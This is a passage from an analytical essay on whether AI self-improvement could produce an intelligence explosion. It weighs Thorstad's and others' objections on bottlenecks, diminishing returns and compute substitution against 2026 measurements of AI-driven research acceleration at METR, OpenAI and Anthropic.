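Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. If intelligence grew 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that increase would take 20 years. Most defenders of the explosion have therefore relied on hyperbolic growth. In a model from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and infinity after 18. Thorstad thinks we should consider such growth very unlikely until someone offers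 many excellent reasons to expect it.

Thorstad is not persuaded by Chalmers's comparison between Turing and an average person. It is drawn from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Sceptics can accept that progress was fast then and still expect it to slow. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing yet far worse at designing computers, so the example is about design skill rather than intelligence.

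The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, agree that the proportionality thesis needs more evidence, but they consider it less outlandish than it looks. It would still hold if a system that is 10 percent more intelligent helped only indirectly, by giving human engineers an idea for a different system, and if the next gain took years of trial and error. It also has to hold only until systems reach superintelligence. These points make the thesis easier to believe, but they also mean that growth could be slow. If each round took two years, the 49 rounds in Chalmers's example would take almost a century.

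Bales and colleagues also raise a problem for both sides. The claim that design ability (C) rises in proportion to intelligence (I) means that C = a × I for some constant a, which makes sense only if amounts of intelligence can be multiplied. If we can only rank systems from less to more intelligent, then neither the proportionality claim nor the claim that returns to intelligence diminish has a definite meaning.

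In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) bases a more recent version of the burden-of-proof argument on the historical record. He counts no cases of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years after Good's paper. He adds that yearly spending on AI research rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Neither point is strong. Good's loop needs a machine that can design better machines, so the decades before anyone had such a machine don't test it. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains had to shrink as models neared the top.

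The burden of proof determines how much we should doubt an explosion before looking at the evidence, but it doesn't rule one out. Smaller claims deserve less doubt, so somebody who expects AI to speed up research tenfold for a few years needs much less evidence than Bostrom does.

### S-curves and the complexity brake

Thorstad's warning about extrapolation has a long history. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 fitted population growth to a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over eight billion. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

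Theodore Modis's 2012 essay "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen" centres on the S-curve. Many things that grow rapidly for a time follow this curve, which is almost exponential at first, then straightens and finally flattens as it nears a limit. On this view, people who predict a singularity are extending the steep part of the curve and ignoring the flattening that follows.

The early part of an S-curve gives very little information about how high the top is. Ord's phases of an explosion also end with a flat top, so he and Modis could agree on the shape of the curve and disagree by a factor of a million about its final level. The S-curve argument is good against infinite growth, which hardly anyone defends, but it needs an estimate of the ceiling to count against a large, finite explosion.

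In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further. He called the resulting slowdown the "complexity brake". He may well be right about neuroscience, but the argument was stronger against AI when people expected that engineers would have to understand human thought before they could build machines to match it. The AI systems of 2026 came from training large networks on data, and their designers understand neither the brain nor the networks very well.

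### Ideas that get harder to find

Allen's brake is a special case of a pattern that economists have measured. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

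His most relevant example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. The industry kept to this pace between 1971 and 2014, but doing so took about eighteen times as much research at the end as at the beginning.

Thorstad grants that AI researchers would be good at keeping track of a large stock of knowledge, and the difficulty of doing so is one reason human researchers have become less productive. But he thinks the main cause lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it. Even a small loss of productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

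The reply, already present in the growth equation, is that the research workforce compounds too, because each discovery in an intelligence explosion adds to the capacity to make more.

The chip figures cover 43 years, or about 21.5 doublings at one every two years. If the research needed for a doubling rose eighteen-fold over that time, each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. Suppose, unrealistically, that AI does all the chip research and that doubling the transistors doubles the AI workforce. Each doubling then needs 14 percent more work than the last but has twice as many workers, so it takes 57 percent as long. If the first takes two years, the whole infinite series takes less than five.

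So Thorstad's best-documented case of declining productivity is also one where the loop would run away if it could be closed. Closing it may not be possible, since somebody would have to build a factory and install the new chips between one doubling and the next. But a fall in research productivity is not in itself an argument against an explosion. One has to compare it with the gain in capability over the same period, and transistor counts rose about three-million-fold while productivity fell eighteen-fold.

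The same comparison affects Thorstad's dispute with Bostrom. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (quality-weighted design effort) divided by "recalcitrance" (the effort needed for each unit of improvement). If the AI supplies the effort and recalcitrance is constant, growth is only exponential. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. He supports this with Moore's law, assuming that roughly constant effort had produced steady doublings.

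Thorstad is right that effort was nowhere near constant. But putting the eighteen-fold rise into Bostrom's model only lowers r from 2 to about 1.8, and the curve still goes to infinity. Thorstad's more serious correction is that the number of transistors doubled, whereas Bostrom's argument requires intelligence to have doubled.

### Physical limits and the software-only reply

Thorstad also uses Moore's law in his argument about physical resources. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that size quantum effects start to interfere with them. Packing more of them into the same space pushes more energy through it, and a circuit can take only so much before it overheats. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. When Thorstad wrote in 2022, many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade, and most of the others thought it already had. He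 expects every other way of improving machine intelligence to meet similar limits eventually.

Physical limits would eventually stop an explosion, but that ceiling may not be near. The limits do suggest that any loop that includes chip factories would be slow, which is why the strongest recent arguments for an explosion leave factories out.

In the Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI did all AI research while the stock of computers stayed the same. "Software" here covers everything except the hardware, including training methods, data and the tools around a finished model. They argue that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI systems doing research than there are leading human researchers. Progress would jump at once, but whether it then kept accelerating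 would depend on how much further research improved the software.

They begin with how quickly AI software becomes more efficient, as measured by the time it takes to halve the computing power needed for a given result:

| Field | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition systems, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
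| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | About 8 months (plausibly 5 to 14) |
| Running language models, by cost, since November 2021 | About 3.6 months |

The last figure is too fast as a measure of software alone, because it also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. The language-model training figure is probably too slow, because it leaves out improvements that companies make after the main training run. Eth and Davidson choose an estimate between the two, about six months.

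Eth and Davidson next compare this with the growth in research effort, which they approximate by the number of human researchers. In Jones's model, when progress is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of researchers. For example, if efficiency doubled every six months while the number of researchers doubled every year, λ/β would be 2, meaning that each doubling of researchers produced two doublings of efficiency. An explosion requires only a ratio above 1. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, so the ratio is probably above 1.

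Using headcounts ignores the fact that, over the same years, AI companies also gave their researchers far more computing power for experiments. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, the researchers alone achieved less than the ratio implies, and adding AI researchers without adding computers would achieve less too. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds evidence that software research has increasing returns, but treats it as suggestive and highly uncertain.

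The past rate of improvement may not last either. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms in general, which found that about a quarter of algorithm families doubled in efficiency in under a year on large problems, while close to half had seen essentially no improvement in decades. The efficiency of AI training has so far improved like the fastest quarter. If it stalled like the algorithms that barely improved, the explosion would end, however many researchers were at work.

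### Bottlenecks

The slowest step in a process limits how fast the whole can go. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, in which nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't. Making the nine-tenths ten times faster makes the whole only about five times faster. Even if the nine-tenths took no time at all, the whole would be only ten times faster, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. Thorstad's candidates for the part that can't be sped up include mining, power generation, building factories, and search algorithms that may already be close to the best possible.

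The arithmetic is indisputable. It puts a cap on the speed-up that depends entirely on how much of the work can't be sped up. If that share is a hundredth, the limit is a hundredfold. Thorstad says that a single bottleneck would be enough to halt an explosion, which is true if he means growth without limit. But Ord's warning about rivals and safety research applies even to a tenfold speed-up with no explosion.

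The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), not to be confused with the Charles Jones of the growth model, built a framework for research of any kind, from cancer drugs to software. The effect of AI in this framework depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A field could therefore have superb AI scientists and still make modest progress if clinical trials took as long as before.

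Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, studies this last kind of obstacle by simulation. An artificial researcher chooses hypotheses to test, and the more intelligent it is, the more likely it is to pick the best one available instead of picking at random. Every test takes the same time, regardless of the researcher's intelligence. A researcher that always picks the best hypothesis is therefore at most ten times faster than one that does so a tenth of the time and otherwise picks at random. When each test took a hundred times longer, to represent work in the physical world, even the researcher that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

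The tenfold limit follows directly from how Luuk defines intelligence. The simulated researcher can improve only until its choices are perfect. It never invents a quicker test or learns more from one result than its rival would, though human scientists do both. The point about time is stronger, because chemical reactions and cell growth take time however intelligent the researcher is. Luuk accepts that this limit largely doesn't apply to digital work, which includes most AI research.

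Eth and Davidson identify two bottlenecks within AI research. A fixed stock of computers limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new generation of models can take months. Eth and Davidson expect both to slow an explosion but not prevent it. Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so each round of progress should allow more and faster experiments in the next.

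### Whether researchers can replace experiments

If a company gained a million AI researchers but no extra computers, the researchers might design cleverer experiments and learn from small ones what used to require large ones. Or they might spend most of their time waiting for computers to run their experiments on.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use AI companies' past spending to estimate the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits progress. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

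A small change in σ can make an enormous difference. This invented example uses their formula, with both inputs equally important at the start and computing power held fixed. The entries give total research effort, starting from 1:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

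With σ at 0.5, an infinite number of researchers would only double the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu then work out when a software-only explosion can happen. In the notation of Jones's model, if σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, which is the condition in the previous section. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of λ counts, so the condition is harder to meet. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as research advances. A fixed number of human researchers would then have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, and the evidence on drugs, crops and chips supports them.

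Their 27 yearly observations cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each company and year, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the computing power used for research and the price of renting it. They then measured how strongly computing power per employee responded when wages rose relative to the price of computing, with a stronger response indicating a higher σ.

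Whitfill and Wu did this in two ways. In the baseline version, they measure the input as raw computing power. In the other, they assume that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current models. As those models grow, the same computers can run fewer such experiments, so they count how many near-frontier experiments a company can run.

The baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour, is 2.58. This makes them strong substitutes, so an explosion is possible. The frontier version gives −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would make researchers and frontier experiments almost perfect complements, and the explosion would stall.

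The contradiction comes from which price is used. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought so much of it that wages made up a falling share of research costs, as happens when one input can replace another. But frontier models were growing so quickly that the cost of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to experiments, as firms do when an input is essential.

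Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ, raw computing power | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

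They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. That seems generous to the baseline, since 0.89 is on the other side of the critical value of 1, though too close to it to support a firm conclusion.

The frontier estimates are steadier, but they have a deeper problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing. They relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments depends on exactly this ratio, so they in effect assumed that the number never changed. They acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result. They also note a problem with the baseline: if raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

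The study's 27 observations can't settle the matter, but they do clarify the disagreement. Eth and Davidson replied to the shortage of computers by arguing that better algorithms let experiments use less computing power. This works if researchers can keep learning from experiments of the same size. It doesn't work in the frontier version, because an algorithm that makes experiments twice as efficient also doubles the effective size of the next frontier model, so researchers can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. An AI that was much better than people at predicting large-scale results from small trials would avoid this problem. A company could test directly whether AI systems have that skill, and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for this sort of evidence.

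### Loops that include the rest of the economy

The arguments so far concern a software explosion with hardware held fixed. But AI would also help design chips, and the income from AI would pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network with two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes the others more productive. Better software helps hardware research, for instance, and better hardware helps software research. In the economic loop, higher output finances more research of every kind. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

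In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Because of that 5 percent, this is not a software-only result. A software feedback loop too weak to cause explosive growth on its own might still do so with a little automation in other sectors.

Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks do not change this outcome if tasks are automated fast enough. That is reasonable, since a bottleneck consists of tasks that nobody has managed to automate. But a sceptic like Thorstad doubts that the last tasks would be automated so quickly. The singularity in the simulation is also mathematical, so Ord's point about generation time applies, and the six years are better read as the time until the equations stop being reliable.

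Trammell and Korinek, in a review of the economics of advanced AI, are more cautious about whether research would drive the growth. They find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would make this transformation happen sooner but might not cause it alone. If they are right, much of the acceleration may have to come from the physical economy, where factories take longer to copy than software.

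### Whether more computation buys more intelligence

Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved roughly in a straight line. If this holds for intelligence in general, exponential growth in intelligence would need computing power to grow faster than exponentially, and hyperbolic growth would need it to grow faster still.

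He makes the same point with transistor counts. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years. Anyone who assumes this has to explain why that increase produced only the computers of 2022, and why a further thousandfold increase should give a machine godlike powers.

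This argument is effective against people who infer growth in intelligence directly from growth in hardware. The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because Elo ratings are logarithmic. Thorstad asks his opponents for a better measure that shows consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizon has grown exponentially and is at least a candidate, though it has the limits that Ord describes.

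More fundamentally, a labour explosion could happen even if more computing power didn't make AI more intelligent, because the extra power could run more copies of the same AI researcher. We can't infer from Thorstad's five fields how much those copies would speed up research. He could answer that a growing number of mediocre researchers would soon run out of things to contribute, and he may be right about problems that need one exceptional insight. His objection is therefore stronger against a rapid rise in the quality of minds, which was the subject of Good's argument, than against a rapid rise in the amount of research.

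### Training on a model's own output

The newest objection is that a language model can't set off an intelligence explosion just by writing an endless supply of text for its successor to train on. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue this in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. A successor that learns to imitate the model perfectly will only match it, and there is no reason to expect the differences that come from imperfect imitation to be improvements. Over several generations, models trained this way can lose rare cases and exaggerate common ones, which researchers call "model collapse".

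A small amount of data from outside the system can prevent this. In a simple model that Zenil and colleagues use, each generation learns from a mixture of its predecessor's output and outside data, and the fraction of the remaining error removed equals the outside share of the mixture. Suppose that share is a half in the first generation, then a third, then a quarter, and so on. The share shrinks towards zero, but so does the error, which falls to a hundredth of its original size after 99 generations. If the share falls faster, from a quarter to a ninth to a sixteenth, about half of the original error remains forever. Zenil and colleagues therefore reject the idea that synthetic data are harmful in themselves, since their effect depends on how a company uses them.

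Their main claim is that judging new code, proofs and designs is now the hard part, because AI has made proposing them very easy. If the same family of models produces and grades the proposals, a rising score may show only that the proposals increasingly match what those models grade highly. A system that improves without limit needs a check that can prove it wrong, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a test of whether a program runs.

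This argument rules out an explosion in a system cut off from every such check, but few people have proposed such a system. Good's machine would design other machines, and whether they worked would be a check on its designs. Zenil and colleagues accept that an AI system could satisfy their condition without people, and they regard the leading systems of 2026 as more than pure language models because these already build and test programs. The checks vary in speed. A proof checker can often check a proof in minutes, but the only sure way to find out whether a new training method produces a better AI researcher is to train one and see what it discovers.

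## What experts believe and what recent measurements show

People who accept the same growth equation can expect very different futures, because nobody knows what numbers to put into it. By late 2026, some well-informed people thought machines might be building their own successors within a year, while others thought the idea had never deserved serious attention. For decades neither side had much data. AI companies and outside evaluators have now begun to publish some, and several people have changed their minds because of it.

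### Who expects what

Tom Davidson, co-author of the Forethought report on software explosions, expects AI systems that do research to vastly outnumber the leading human researchers. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he estimates that fewer than a hundred people drive the biggest innovations in AI today. He has also raised the possibility of a thousandfold leap in capabilities in a single year.

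Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on a naive extrapolation in November 2026, full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. He saw no clear bottleneck, but he allows that one could still appear or that AI companies could choose to stop.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in deep learning could come "as soon as 2027", The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports. He reasons from mathematics, where an upgrade to one of OpenAI's models was followed by a series of answers to long-standing questions, and from the fact that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years.

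A second group expects strong acceleration but no singularity in the strict sense. Ord, for example, thinks any faster-than-exponential period would probably end when the generation time stops falling. Jack Clark also takes this view, at least in his lecture to the IMF, where people stay in the loop. Sam McCandlish, who co-founded Anthropic with Clark, made a more limited claim in a November post quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found the size of the effect hard to determine.

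Others expect change to take decades. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would spread slowly, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to reorganize around a new tool. The researcher Ege Erdil has argued that a shortage of computing power would hold back automated research. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but he also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

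Finally, some people reject the idea itself. In 2008 the psychologist Steven Pinker said there was "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it will happen, and that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem. The first argument still holds, but the second is much weaker now, because the AI systems of 2026 came in large part from applying far more processing power to fairly simple training methods.

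The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024, called the singularity an urban legend. He granted that it was possible in principle, but worried more that people would hand authority to machines that didn't understand what they were doing. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, objected in 2000 that software was getting slower and more bloated even as hardware improved. More recently he has argued that AI is a tool built from the work of many people and that we shouldn't think of it as a creature. Neither Dennett's worry nor Lanier's later argument has much bearing on how fast AI could improve, because people could still use AI to build better AI even if everyone saw it as a tool.

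El Louadi objects on political grounds, arguing that talk of runaway machines distracts people from the concentration of money and computing power in a few companies. That could be true even if the loop is real.

### Changes of mind

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind the most. In 2008 he doubted that a singularity would happen within the next couple of centuries. In a 2023 interview he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He was shaken by how capable language models were, even though they were much simpler than he had thought a mind would have to be. His new view is about how hard machine intelligence is to achieve, and it doesn't settle whether such intelligence can improve itself without end.

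Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason. That progress is a good reason to expect more from AI in fields with proofs to check, but a weaker reason to expect the same in fields where a result takes months to confirm.

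The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR estimated a speedup of about 2 times at one company. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this estimate led some other experts to bring their expectations forward.

### Surveys

Katja Grace and colleagues put the best-known survey question about the intelligence explosion to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2015. They asked the researchers to suppose that AI did nearly all research and development, then to rate the argument that the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Of those who answered, 12 percent thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, 17 percent "likely", 21 percent "about even", 24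 percent "unlikely" and 26 percent "quite unlikely".

The respondents were evenly split on whether the argument had at least an even chance of being right. Their answers are also dated, since they came years before ChatGPT existed. When Grace and colleagues asked again in a 2023 survey of 2,778 authors, slightly more than half gave the argument at least an even chance. Forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task changed much more. In 2022 the respondents as a group gave this an even chance of happening by 2060, and a year later by 2047.

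In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, began surveying a standing panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies. One question described three scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of the panel would eventually judge each to be closest to what had happened. The average answer was 23 percent for rapid progress, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms every human software engineer. The average for slow progress was 28 percent, leaving about half for the scenario in between. The institute published these results in November 2025, before most of the measurements described below.

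None of these polls shows whether AI self-improvement would keep accelerating. For the explosion question, respondents had to suppose that AI already does the research and then consider a tenfold speed-up, which could happen without a singularity. The panel's rapid scenario describes what AI can do by a certain date, not how it got there. Small changes in wording also have large effects. The 2023 respondents gave 2047 for machines that are better and cheaper at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of every occupation, although the two ought to arrive fairly close together.

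Fewer than a quarter of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted replied. Someone who knows how to train a neural network doesn't necessarily know how to forecast, or how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is a question for economists. The people with the most relevant information may be unable to share it. McCandlish says that outsiders find it hard to judge the pace of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. Even researchers who think about the question professionally disagree. In one set of interviews that Transformer cites, their estimates of how much automation would speed up progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

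### Longer tasks

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, or grow roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

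That is strong evidence that AI can take on longer and longer tasks in AI development, but it is not evidence of a runaway loop. A constant doubling time is ordinary exponential growth, which the chip industry sustained for more than forty years with human researchers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures began rising faster in 2024. But the change seems to coincide with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were invented by people. Epoch adds that the speed-up may be limited to subjects such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the model's answers and train it on the correct ones.

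Kinniment and colleagues also tried tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's researchers had models design new tests of AI and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test next is a large part of research, so these failures matter more to the self-improvement loop than another doubling on software tasks would.

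Long horizons are also hard to measure precisely. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range for one model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. At the current pace of progress, going from the low end of that range to the high end would take more than a year.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Test tasks are tidier than real work, so it helps that OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents finish its researchers' own tasks unaided. An agent here is an AI system that works through a task by itself, running programs and correcting its mistakes as it goes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives these success rates for 2026:

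| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could finish at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. This is consistent with METR's trend, which would imply a nearly fourfold increase over the same period, but doesn't confirm it.

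Success rates varied widely around the average. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents struggle to plan experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

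Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same kind of data to argue that the famous trend lines are badly misleading. He calculates that if the required success rate is 80 percent instead of 50 percent, OpenAI's agents can handle real tasks of only about 16 minutes, and Google's about 9 minutes. Estimates of task length based on METR's tests and Epoch's capability index are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

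A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. Naam knows this, and his more important claim is that the real-world figure is also growing much more slowly. He bases that on OpenAI's data from June to October, a short period, and on a demanding standard of success. The right standard depends on the work. An agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time can try again if a computer can easily check the result, but it may save no time if a person has to find the mistakes.

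OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, they value a team with agents as much as a team two-thirds larger without them. That is a big gain from such a new tool, but the agents are still far from doing the work without people.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

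In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's model research and development, up from none in February. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says* (2026) explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, still under human supervision. About 90 percent of the work involves "collaboration", in which Claude does large parts under close human direction. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that more than 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at the company at any one time in August.

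The 26 percent figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster research goes. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervision takes time and the tasks Claude leads may be less important. The figure does support the narrower claim that AI went from leading none of this work to leading a quarter of it in about six months. That rate can't last long, since a share can't exceed 100 percent, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

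The amount of code written is also a poor measure of research speed. In June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average between 2021 and 2025. Suppose that they used to spend half their time on code and half on other work, and that research needs the two in fixed proportions. Even if code took no time to write, spending all their time on the other work could only double the output of each. An eightfold increase therefore means either that code can replace some of the other work or that much of the extra code adds little. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has modelled what the figure implies for the speed of research. He presents the result as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

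### How much faster Anthropic is moving

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks.

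That estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. One explanation is that the older scores understated how good Anthropic's early models were, in which case part of the apparent speed-up would not be real. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

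METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help, and AI added the other 0.7. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR was confident that Anthropic had not been scaling up its training runs any faster than before, but Anthropic could also have spent more on experiments and staff.

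Outsiders can't resolve this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and did, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central point.

Employees using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. One reason to doubt this estimate is that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the employees' estimates came from informal polls and interviews.

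If the employees are roughly right, something other than labour is holding back progress. In the formula that Whitfill and Wu used for researchers and computing power, twelve times as much labour with the same computers raises research effort 5-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2, 3.5-fold if it is 1, and 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. This shows how a huge gain for each researcher could bring only a modest gain for the company. The lowest figure is close to METR's 1.9, but the match is weak evidence because the computers weren't held fixed and the formula's other inputs are invented. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the following year.

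A twofold speedup would become an explosion only if the multiple kept rising, perhaps to 4 and then to 10, as each better model contributed more to the next. METR found that AI's contribution was growing, and the employees' estimates of their own productivity had doubled within a few months. Both signs would appear early in an explosion, but also early in an S-curve, where growth later levels off.

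People remain essential to AI development for now. The CNA article *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* quotes METR's caution that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training.

### The fall in pretraining loss

The steepest curve in the dispute comes from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki published the pretraining loss of the company's models since 2022. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. On text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models score below 0.8.

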